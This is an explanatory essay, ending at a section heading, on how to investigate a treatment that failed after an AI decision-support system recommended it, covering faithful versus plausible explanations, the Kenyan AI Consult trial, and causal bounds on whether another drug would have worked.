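# Explaining why a treatment failed when an AI system recommended it

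## What has to be explained when an AI-recommended treatment fails

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice may be a warning that a dose is too high, a score for the risk of sepsis, or a recommendation of one drug over another. Older systems apply rules that people wrote. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives a formula from the records of past patients. Since 2024, a very large number of doctors have also begun consulting chatbots built for medicine.

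A treatment fails when the patient does not improve, gets worse or comes to harm within a stated time after treatment. If an AI system recommended the treatment, somebody then has to explain the failure to the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court. The explanation has to answer three questions: why the system recommended this treatment, why the treatment did not help this patient, and why the clinician followed the advice. A complete and correct answer to any one of these can still leave the other two open.

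### A constructed case

The case is constructed: there is no such patient, and the round numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy.

A 67-year-old woman with reduced kidney function comes to a clinic with a lung infection. The clinic's software contains a prediction model, which turns recorded patient data into a probability or score. The model predicts an 80% chance of success with antibiotic A and 70% with antibiotic B, and the system recommends A. The clinician agrees. Five days later she is worse, and a hospital admits her. It then emerges that another clinic had given her a related antibiotic two weeks before she received A, and that her record did not show it.

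Most people who hear this will reasonably focus on the missing prescription, because a course of one antibiotic can leave behind bacteria that resist both that drug and chemically related ones. But the missing prescription is relevant to each question in a different way, and each question needs its own evidence.

The model calculated its recommendation from the woman's record, so a complete account of the calculation would list her age, her kidney function and whatever else the record held. Her earlier antibiotic was missing from the record and could appear in that account only as a blank. The model may have an input for recent antibiotics and have treated the empty field as "none", in which case a better record would have changed the scores. Or it may have no such input, and even a complete record would have produced the same 80% and 70%. These faults need different repairs, and nothing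 about her illness can show which one occurred.

Now take the infection. Suppose the hospital laboratory grows the bacteria and finds that they resist A. That would go a long way towards explaining why A did not help, and it would reveal nothing about where the 80% came from. There are rivals to this explanation too. The infection may be viral. The clinician may have cut the dose too far in order to spare her kidneys, or she may have stopped taking the tablets. It is also possible that the forecast was perfectly sound, since a correct 80% means that 20 patients in every 100 fail on A. (Thirty would fail on B. Whether *she* would have recovered on B is a harder matter, because nobody can treat the same woman twice from the same starting point.)

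The clinician's part in the decision needs its own explanation. One clinician might have settled on A before looking at the screen. Another might have asked about recent antibiotics and received a mistaken answer, and a third might have simply picked the option with the higher number, 80 rather than 70. All three would have written the same prescription. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that participants typically formed their own view and then used a language model to check it, which gives some reason to take the first possibility seriously. For a clinician who works like that, "because the system recommended it" would be a false account of the decision, even though the system did recommend it.

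People usually suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) separates errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement, from errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. If the clinician was not leaning towards B and had no sign of trouble, the advice displaced no better judgement. But the software did not flag recent antibiotics, and if that is why nobody asked about them, the error was one of omission. Only evidence about what the clinician knew and did can settle this. The answer may matter a good deal in law, since the care provider is the liable party in most US states, according to the head of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner,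 2026).

Some writers doubt that anyone needs the system's reasons at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on the question and finds no consensus. One side argues that doctors prescribe acetaminophen and metformin without fully knowing how they work, so a well-tested but opaque model should be no more troubling. A critic replies, using lithium as the example, that the doctor at least knows which factors went into the decision to prescribe. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since how a drug acts in the body helps explain why a treatment worked or failed, while the factors that favoured the drug explain why it was recommended. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully knowing how they work, and that is tolerable. It does not follow that, after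 a patient has been harmed, it is tolerable not to know why the drug was recommended. The model's accuracy may still be a good reason to use it in the first place.

### Kinds of system, and the reasons they leave behind

How much of the recommendation anyone can recover depends on what sort of system made it.

**Written rules** are the simplest to explain. A rule might lower the dose of a drug whenever kidney function falls below a set value. If the treatment fails, an investigator can look up the rule, the value that triggered it and usually the guideline it came from. The rule may still have been wrong for this patient.

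**Prediction models** produce a number, such as the 80% in the constructed case, without giving a reason for it. Many products add a feature attribution, which divides the model's output among the patient's recorded characteristics, for example by subtracting some points for age and some for kidney function. In image analysis, the equivalent is a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that carried the most weight. An attribution comes from a further calculation on the model, and that calculation has its own assumptions.

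**Models that estimate treatment effects** aim at a different quantity: how much this patient's chance of success would change if she received A instead of B. It is tempting to get this by subtracting 70 from 80. Suppose, though, that both drugs cure 85% of mild infections and 60% of severe ones, and that the prediction model has no measure of severity. Suppose also that doctors in the past mostly kept A for mild cases, so that 80% of the patients on A had mild infections and only 40% of those on B did. The success rates then come out as follows:

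- for A, 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%
- for B, 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%

The drugs are equally good, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from which patients doctors chose to give each drug. Both predictions are still accurate as predictions. A treatment-effect model tries to remove this distortion, either by learning from randomised trials or by comparing past patients who were alike in everything on record. It provides an estimated difference, along with the assumptions the estimate depends on. When the data come from ordinary practice, the main assumption is that the record includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery.

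**Language models** produce text, so they can supply a stated rationale, meaning the reasons the model writes for its own recommendation. The best-known medical product of this kind in the United States is OpenEvidence, a free app for physicians. *Have a thorny medical question?* (Lohr, 2026) reports that a doctor who enters a patient's characteristics and symptoms gets back a summary of the most likely diagnoses and those most important not to miss, with links to the research articles behind it. This summary is far more readable than a score. The links let a doctor check whether the literature supports the advice, but they do not show that those articles led the model to it.

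In practice, a language model may also lack information that is in the patient's record. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, announced in March 2026 that it would link to OpenEvidence from inside the patient's electronic record, but Lohr reports that the arrangement gives the company no access to patient data, so the answer depends on what the doctor types. Even if the record in the constructed case had shown the earlier prescription, a language model consulted this way would not have had it unless the clinician had noticed it and typed it in.

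A product can combine these types. For instance, a language model may put a prediction model's score into sentences, and then the score and the sentences each need explaining.

### How widely clinicians use them

Surveys of "AI use" in medicine give large numbers, most of which have little to do with choosing treatments. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% for "awareness or use" combines the 72% who use at least one AI application in their practice with the 9% who are unsure what their practice offers. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%.

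Other surveys also found that far fewer respondents used AI for decisions than used it at all. The Nuffield Trust's *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* reports that 28% of 2,108 general practitioners in Britain said in a 2025 survey that they used AI in clinical practice. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that, of the 597 who named their tasks, 28% used it for clinical decision-making and 57% for note-taking. Roughly 8% of everyone surveyed therefore reported using AI for decisions. In an international survey, *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology*, 86.7% of respondents had used AI in practice or research and 6.1% had used it for decision support.

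These figures probably understate how often software now influences treatment. A doctor who asks a chatbot which antibiotic suits a patient with poor kidney function could honestly tick "summaries of medical research" on a questionnaire. Usage logs avoid that problem, and a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 examined 271 million queries to OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that monthly active users, who include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%.

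The company supplied the data, and three of the study's co-authors work for it. *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* (2026), a French-language commentary, points out that the study measured use, not whether the answers were right or the patients did well. It also notes that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis and examination questions. The evidence on reliability is therefore thinnest for treatment, which doctors ask about most. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions doctors asked fell outside their own field, where they are least equipped to catch a bad answer.

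The best figures for software that hospitals install themselves are older. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had prediction models in their electronic records in 2024. Among hospitals with such models, 43% used them to recommend treatments in 2023 and 45% did in 2024. The 2024 figure is equivalent to about a third of all US hospitals, though few clinicians at a given hospital may consult the recommendations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals had language models or other generative AI in their electronic records in 2024.

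### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the system's output. A plausible explanation sounds right to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction is standard in research on language-processing systems, and the usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible even when the output is wrong.

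Suppose the screen in the constructed case had displayed the line "A preferred because of reduced kidney function." Most clinicians would accept that, since kidney function affects the choice and dose of many antibiotics. Now suppose an engineer replays the case, running the same version of the system on the stored inputs but with the kidney values changed to normal. If the scores are still 80% and 70%, the recommendation did not depend on her kidneys, and the explanation on the screen was plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation might be that the model scores A above B for nearly every patient, because doctors used A mostly for mild infections. That sounds much less like medical reasoning, but it would be far more useful to whoever has to prevent the next failure.

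It is easy to build a system that generates plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and is then attached to a model. Its output resembles what people say about such decisions, with no guarantee that the model worked that way. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Because legal consequences depend on it, they suggest, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. A hospital committee reviewing a failed treatment is in much the same position as the judge.

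*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that any check of whether an explanation is faithful to the model be capable of refuting the explanation. The replay meets this condition because the scores might have moved. A clinician's approval does not, because a clinician would approve a sensible-sounding explanation whatever the model had done. A cruder test is to scramble the model's internal numbers at random and ask for the explanation again. If the explanation does not change, it was never about the model. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since an explanation can name the main factor correctly but leave out the second. For language models, the checks are still unsettled. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)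 reports that the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

An interpretable model largely avoids the problem because a person can follow its whole calculation from input to output. For example, CURB-65, a score doctors use to grade the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The woman in the constructed case gets a point for her age and may well get another for urea. Poor kidney function raises urea by itself, so a doctor can see that the second point may reflect her old condition and not the new infection, which a bare percentage would have hidden. Greengrass points out that reading an interpretable system can be part of checking it, whereas a generated rationale is another output that needs checking.

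Blackman and Veerapen warn that an explanation can seem rational while the output is wrong. CURB-65 does not account for recent antibiotics, so a doctor could verify every point of the woman's score without learning why she was worse after five days on antibiotic A.

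## Did the treatment fail, and would another have worked?

Before explaining why antibiotic A did not help the woman in the constructed case, a reviewer has to establish that it failed. She was worse after five days and went into hospital, so it seems to have failed. A reviewer who looked on day two could easily have mistaken a success for a failure, because many people with a lung infection feel no better after two days on an antibiotic that is working. And if she had gone into hospital on day five with a broken wrist, that bad outcome would probably have had nothing to do with A.

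### Establishing the failure

Reviewers can reduce bias by deciding which events count as failure, and over how many days, before they open the file. They should also reach their verdict without knowing what the software advised, since someone who knows a computer recommended the drug may mistake an ordinary relapse for a computer error. They also need the base rate, meaning how often treatment fails in similar patients anyway.

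A trial in Kenya illustrates the work involved. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. As the officer types up the visit, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) reads the notes and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns, with suggestions the officer can accept or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed data from 9,347 of them.

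They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event. Safety events ranged from death to a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. This definition is broader than failing to get better, since many people recover after an inappropriate prescription.

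Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. For each reported event, two of six Kenyan family physicians independently read a summary and decided whether the event met the definition and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they could not agree after discussion, a third decided. The summaries did not reveal the officer's group, and the physicians could not see anything the AI had written.

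This is a fair way to compare two groups, but the physicians could not have said whether the AI's advice caused any particular failure, because they had not read it. A hospital that wants both a fair verdict and an explanation therefore has to decide whether the treatment failed before it looks at what the AI recommended.

### What the trial found

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the lower odds with the tool could be due to chance.

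The raw rates lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted figure leans towards it, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another, Pipeline, contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw rates make the AI group look worse than it should, and the adjustment corrects for this. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the mix of mild and severe infections made two equally good drugs seem ten points apart.

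The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a much bigger effect than the trial found. Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect from software that only comments on a clinician's plan. A smaller benefit remains possible, since the estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Simulations suggested that a trial measuring only deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is a small share of the 9,000 patients, but with only 196 failures, the missing outcomes could have affected the result.

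The most useful number here for explaining a single case may be the 2.0% of patients, about 20 in every 1,000, whose treatment failed without any AI. Given that rate, a failure after an AI-assisted visit is by itself hardly evidence against the AI.

The base rate also depends on the definition, even in the same clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at Penda, compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. When callers asked patients about a week later how they felt, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were no better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded that study and took part in it. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, though OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance.

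Korom and colleagues also had 108 physicians rate the written records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, the raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Judging from the published effect sizes, they found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 4% of patients felt no better, so errors were more than ten times as common as failures. A reviewer who looks for a mistake in a failed case will probably find one, but would probably have found one in a successful case too.

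They also found that patients whose medication the raters considered inappropriate were *less* likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%). This convenient measure of failure can therefore be misleading, because a patient who asks for an antibiotic, gets one she does not need and goes home satisfied would count as a success.

### Who judges that the advice was to blame

The Kenyan trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. A study physician reviewed each one with the principal investigator, and the expert panel then made the final judgement about its cause. The panel attributed none to the AI. The panel's judgements are expert opinions about individual cases, which is also what a hospital committee could offer.

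The panel separately reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's advice | 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, 11 unsafe and inappropriate |
| Whether the officer followed it | 195 fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether that choice was justified | 284 yes, 716 no |

So the advice was poor in 42 cases, or about 4%, while the panel called the officers' response to it unjustified in 72%. Officers rejected all of the advice in only 232 of the 1,000 cases and followed all of it in only 195, so in at least 289 of the cases the panel called unjustified, the officer must have followed part of it. "The AI recommended the treatment" can therefore be misleading, because the patient may have received only part of what the AI recommended. If an alert recommends a different antibiotic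 and a test, and the officer changes the antibiotic but skips the test, the patient may get worse because the test wasn't done.

Such judgements may be unreliable. In the earlier Penda study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.22 for whether a visit contained a treatment error, even though the physicians had received training and worked examples and could ask questions at regular office hours.

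Drug safety specialists faced this problem decades ago. Their best-known tool for it is the Naranjo scale of 1981, a ten-item questionnaire for deciding whether a drug caused an adverse reaction. A reaction gains points if, for example, it began after the patient took the drug, eased when she stopped and returned when she started again. It loses a point if something else could have caused it. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". Naranjo and his colleagues had six raters judge 63 suspected reactions. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 without the questionnaire, much like the Penda raters, and from 0.69 to 0.86 with it. Later evaluations of the scale have mostly found less agreement than the 1981 study did.

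A questionnaire like this fits the woman's problem badly, though it would help a hospital if antibiotic A had given her a rash. The scale depends heavily on what happens when the patient stops the drug, and stopping an antibiotic that was not working does not clear up an infection. The scale is also meant to judge whether a drug caused an event, but her family will want to know whether antibiotic B would have prevented it. Raters can also agree with each other and all be wrong, since there is no independent record of the true cause to check them against.

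In the Penda study, the software also ran silently for officers who could not see its alerts, so that researchers could read them later. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit to one of those officers. The software had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and the reviewers concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the officer had seen and followed them. That is a reasonable opinion, but nobody can check whether the patient would have lived.

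### The outcome that nobody observes

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, define the individual treatment effect as the difference between one person's outcome with a treatment and the same person's outcome without it:

individual treatment effect = Y(1, u) − Y(0, u)

Here *u* stands for the person, and Y(1, u) and Y(0, u) are what would happen to that person with and without the treatment. For two antibiotics, write Y(A) and Y(B), and let 1 mean failure and 0 recovery. The woman took A and did not recover, so her Y(A) is 1. Her Y(B) is a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If it is 1, the choice between A and B made no difference to whether she recovered. If it is 0, she would have recovered if she had taken B instead.

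A doctor can give her B on day six, but by then she is sicker and has had five days of A. No one can now observe Y(B), the outcome she would have had if she had started B on day one.

Software advertised as making individual predictions does not solve this problem. It estimates an average difference among patients who share her recorded characteristics, which Mueller and Pearl distinguish from the individual effect. In their example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a drug trial. The average effect is zero, but the drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%.

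### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Since nobody can observe Y(B), the best available answer is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the failure would not have happened under the alternative treatment, given that it happened under the one used. A randomised trial usually cannot determine its exact value, but can sometimes rule out much of the range from 0 to 100%.

Every patient falls into one of four groups:

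| | Would recover on B | Would fail on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Would recover on A** | recovers either way | fails only on B |
| **Would fail on A** | fails only on A | fails either way |

The woman is somewhere in the bottom row. The probability of necessity is the share of that row who fail only on A.

Let f(A) and f(B) be the failure rates that a randomised trial finds for the two drugs. The bottom row makes up f(A) of all patients, and the right-hand column makes up f(B). The trial gives these totals without the four separate boxes, because each patient in it took only one drug. But the totals limit what the boxes can contain. Let *d* be the proportion who fail either way. Then the proportion who fail only on A is f(A) − d, and

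probability of necessity = (f(A) − d) / f(A)

Those who fail either way are all among those who fail on B, so *d* cannot be larger than f(B). Putting in that largest value gives the lower bound:

probability of necessity ≥ max(0, (f(A) − f(B)) / f(A))

There is also a smallest possible *d*. If 80% of patients fail on A and 60% fail on B, the two groups have to overlap by at least 40%, because together they add up to 140%. In general *d* is at least f(A) + f(B) − 1, and this gives the upper bound:

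probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − f(B)) / f(A))

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) trace these bounds to a 1989 paper by Robins and Greenland.

If a randomised trial confirms the figures on the woman's screen, 20% of patients fail on A and 30% fail on B. Among patients who fail on A, the share B would have rescued could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Out of 100 patients, the 20 who fail on A might all be among the 30 who would fail on B, in which case B would have rescued none of them. Or the two groups might not overlap at all, and B would have rescued all 20. The trial supports recommending A, but because its results are equally compatible with both cases, it doesn't show whether A was the wrong drug for her.

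Her earlier prescription changes this once somebody searches for it later and finds it. Suppose that among patients who recently took a related antibiotic, 50% fail on A and 20% fail on B. Of every 100 such patients, 50 fail on A. Between 0 and 20 of those 50 would also have failed on B, so between 30 and 50 of them would have recovered on B. She is one of the patients who failed on A, so the probability that B would have worked for her is between 60% and 100%.

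| Fail on A | Fail on B | Probability that B would have worked, given failure on A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% to 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% to 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% to 50% |

The lower bound passes 50% exactly when A fails more than twice as often as B, a threshold that also appears in some courts' tests of causation. We can conclude that B would probably *not* have helped only when both drugs have high failure rates, as in the bottom row. The upper bound is 100% when failure rates are low, which is what most doctors see most of the time.

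The same formula applies to the Kenyan trial, where it bounds the probability that a patient whose treatment failed after a visit with AI Consult would have done better without it. The raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, give a lower bound of about 7%. The adjusted comparison, which favours the tool, gives a lower bound of 0. The upper bound is 100%. So even a careful trial with more than 9,000 patients doesn't show whether any particular one of those 102 patients would have done better without the software.

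### What the bounds assume

The failure rates have to come from a randomised trial, or from data in which no unmeasured factor influenced both the choice of drug and the recovery. Treatments A and B also have to be the same for her as they were in the trial. If the clinician cut her dose to protect her kidneys, the trial's 50% failure rate is for a slightly different treatment from the one she received. Trials also estimate these rates with error, and few would have enough patients with a recent related prescription to estimate the 50% and 20% precisely.

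The bounds also depend on which patients the woman is compared with. They are 0% to 100% if she is compared with all patients who have her infection, and 60% to 100% if she is compared only with those who had a recent prescription. Both ranges are correct, but the narrower group is better because it uses more of what is known about her. Also accounting for her kidney function could change the bounds again.

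The range narrows to a single number if we also assume that no patient who fails on B would have recovered on A. Everyone who fails on B would then also have failed on A, and the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, 60%. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. It is plausible when comparing a poison with no poison, but much less so when comparing two antibiotics that kill different bacteria.

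The table of four groups also assumes that the woman's outcome on B was already settled, even if nobody could know it. It may have been partly a matter of chance. Watson and Beckers show that, without further assumptions, the bounds would then stay the same. They also show that if the record contained every factor that mattered and the rest was luck, the outcome on A would carry no information about the outcome on B. The probability of necessity would then be B's success rate, which is 70% with the original figures and 80% with the corrected ones.

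They also propose a milder kind of monotonicity, in which A is at least as likely to fail as B for every kind of patient in the group. With failure rates of 50% for A and 20% for B, their formula then gives a range of 60% to about 89%. These figures differ only because they rest on different assumptions, and no trial of A against B can show which assumption is right. An honest report on her case would give the wide range, followed by the effect of each assumption on it.

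### Same trial result, different harm

Records of ordinary practice can sometimes narrow the range further. Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug for a deadly disease. In their randomised trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. They then add a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, as 70% of each sex did. Among men, the survival rate was 70% both for those who took it and for those who didn't. Among women, it was 27% for those who took it and 70% for those who didn't.

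From this they conclude that the drug would save 28% of women and kill none, while it would save 49% of men and kill 21%. Of every 100 men in the survey, 70 took the drug and 49 of those survived. The trial shows that only 49 men in 100 would survive on the drug. The takers who survived account for all 49, so none of the 30 avoiders would have survived on it. Likewise, 21 of the avoiders survived, and only 21 men in 100 would survive without the drug, so none of the takers would have survived without it. The drug therefore saved the 49 takers who lived, and it would have killed the 21 avoiders who lived.

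Of every 100 women, 70 took the drug and 51 of those died. The trial shows that 51 in 100 women die on the drug, so these 51 are all the women who would die on it, and every woman who avoided it would have survived on it. The 21 avoiders who lived are all the women who would survive without the drug, so no taker would have survived by refusing it, and the drug harms no woman.

Based on the trial alone, the probability that a person who died on the drug would have lived without it is between 0 and 41% for either sex. Adding the survey brings it down to 0 for women. For a man who died in the drug arm of the trial, it becomes 41%, since 21 of the 51 men who die on the drug would have lived without it. But for a man who *chose* the drug and died, it is 0, because no man who chose it could have lived without it. Whether the drug may be to blame for a man's death therefore depends on how he came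 to take it. This suggests that a reviewer could learn more from data on patients whose treatment an AI system picked than from a trial alone.

The result is clever, but I don't expect hospitals will be able to use it often. Mueller and Pearl describe their example as an extreme case, and they assume a perfect trial and an unbiased survey of the same population. The range narrows to a single number because the survey totals match the trial totals exactly. If the survey is off by a few points, the ranges widen again.

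### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Mueller and Pearl want doctors to use such figures when they choose treatments. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn disagree. As Watson and Beckers summarise the debate, Dawid and Senn think doctors should ignore counterfactuals and give whichever treatment has the better average result for similar patients. They object that Mueller and Pearl's approach treats withholding the drug as the natural default and counts only departures from it as harm. They also point out that the proportions of patients who benefit and who suffer usually cannot be worked out from data without unrealistic assumptions.

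Under one version of the counterfactual rule, which is meant to protect patients from harm, a doctor treats only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. For men, the invented drug has a 49% chance of benefit and a 21% chance of harm, so the rule would withhold it. Yet the drug more than doubles men's chance of survival, since 79% die without it and 51% die with it.

Watson and Beckers answer only the complaint about missing data. They argue that the rule does not require the exact chance of harm, since an upper limit may be enough. They take the same trial, with survival of 49% and 21%, and pair it with a different invented survey. Under the three-to-one rule, treatment is justified if the drug harms fewer than 14% of patients. Based on the trial alone, the figure could be as high as 21%, so the trial does not show whether treatment is justified. Adding the survey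 lowers the limit to 16%, which is still too high, and adding their milder monotonicity assumption lowers it to 11.5%, which is low enough. So one more assumption sometimes makes it possible to reach a decision using the rule.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud raised objections related to Dawid and Senn's, and the argument has since moved to the meaning of "harm". In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare two definitions. Under the counterfactual definition, a treatment does harm if some patients would have done better on the standard treatment. Under the interventionist definition, it does harm if its average outcome is worse than the standard treatment's, after someone has assigned a value to each possible outcome. They object that the counterfactual definition can rank treatments in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

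They show this with invented results for latent tuberculosis, an infection that is present but not yet active:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest stay as they are.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects, and half develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists the weak drugs.

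In pairwise comparisons, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones, so the ranking runs in a circle. These comparisons count how many patients do better but ignore by how much, so avoiding death counts no more than avoiding nausea. Ranking the options by their average outcomes cannot produce a circle, but the averages depend on the values someone assigns to the outcomes, and Sawant and Stensrud accept that a suitable choice of values can put these three options in any order.

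Dawid and Senn seem to me to have the better argument about how to choose a treatment. A doctor can prescribe based on f(A) and f(B) without knowing who would have failed on both. But a reviewer looking back may ask whether a particular patient would have recovered on B, and that counterfactual outcome can't be determined from an average. Dawid has also written about this backward-looking problem, under the name "causes of effects". The tuberculosis example shows that the reviewer needs to say which alternative is meant, because "a better treatment was available" may be true if the alternative is B but false if it is C.

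### When more than one thing went wrong

The woman's treatment may have failed for several reasons. Suppose that the software recommended A without knowing about the earlier antibiotic, and that the clinician also reduced the dose too much. Each cause has its own probability of necessity, but these probabilities are not shares of the blame.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the probability that the worker would have escaped it without smoking is (4.51 − 0.67) / 4.51, or 85%. The probability that the worker would have escaped it without asbestos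 is 79%. The two add up to 164% because many such cancers need both exposures, so removing either one would have prevented them.

They solve this by considering each way the cancer could have come about. If only one exposure mattered, they assign it all the responsibility. If the cancer needed both exposures, or if either would have been enough, they split the responsibility equally. If the worker would have had cancer anyway, they assign none to either exposure. Averaging over these possibilities gives smoking 51.8% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.6% and the worker's background risk 2.7%.

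The same formula works for the woman. Suppose the failure rates at full dose are still 50% on A and 20% on B, and cutting the dose raises them to 60% and 30%. The formula then assigns 50% of the responsibility to the choice of A, 17% to the reduced dose, and the remaining 33% to an infection that full-dose B would not have cured either.

These percentages are less objective than they look. Luo and colleagues split the credit equally as a convention, for fairness, and no experiment could confirm that split. The method also assumes that neither factor can ever benefit a patient. This is easy to accept for asbestos but doubtful for the reduced dose, which a clinician chooses because a full dose might injure failing kidneys.

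### Treating the same patient more than once

For some illnesses, a repeated crossover trial in one patient, often called an n-of-1 trial, can get closer to a treatment's effect on that individual. The patient switches between treatments in random order, with a gap for each to wear off before the next begins. Ideally, neither the patient nor the doctor knows which treatment the patient is taking.

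Suppose a woman with regular migraines treats six attacks with A and six with B, and A fails five times while B fails once. The formula for the bounds still applies, with attacks in place of patients. For an attack that A failed to stop, the probability that B would have stopped it is at least 80%. This figure comes from her own attacks, so it does not depend on finding other people who resemble her. It is still a probability, because no single attack receives both drugs from the same starting point. It is also imprecise, because six attacks on each drug give only rough rates.

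Such trials can also correct a false explanation. In the British SAMSON trial, published in 2020, 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects spent a year alternating between months on a statin, months on dummy tablets and months on no tablets. On average, their symptoms were almost as bad on the dummy tablets as on the statin and much milder with no tablets, so most of what they had blamed on the drug came from the act of taking a tablet.

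All this works only if the condition is long-lasting and fairly stable, the treatments take effect and wear off quickly, and a failure does no lasting damage. Chronic pain and some sleep problems qualify. These requirements rule out operations, which can't be undone, and any illness in which a failed treatment may mean death.

The woman's lung infection also can't be returned to its original state to test B. It will either clear up or get worse, and a course of A may leave behind bacteria that respond differently to B. If the hospital switches her to B and she recovers, her recovery won't show that B would have worked from the start, though her family may well think so. By then she will also have had hospital care, perhaps with oxygen and fluids, and her body will have had several more days to fight the infection.

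## Reconstructing the recommendation and finding the error

In the constructed case, the recommendation is much easier to investigate than the woman's infection. An engineer can replay the recommendation, unlike the treatment, if the clinic kept the data that went into the software and the vendor still has the same version. The investigation starts with saving the evidence, because some of it disappears within days.

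### Preserving the record

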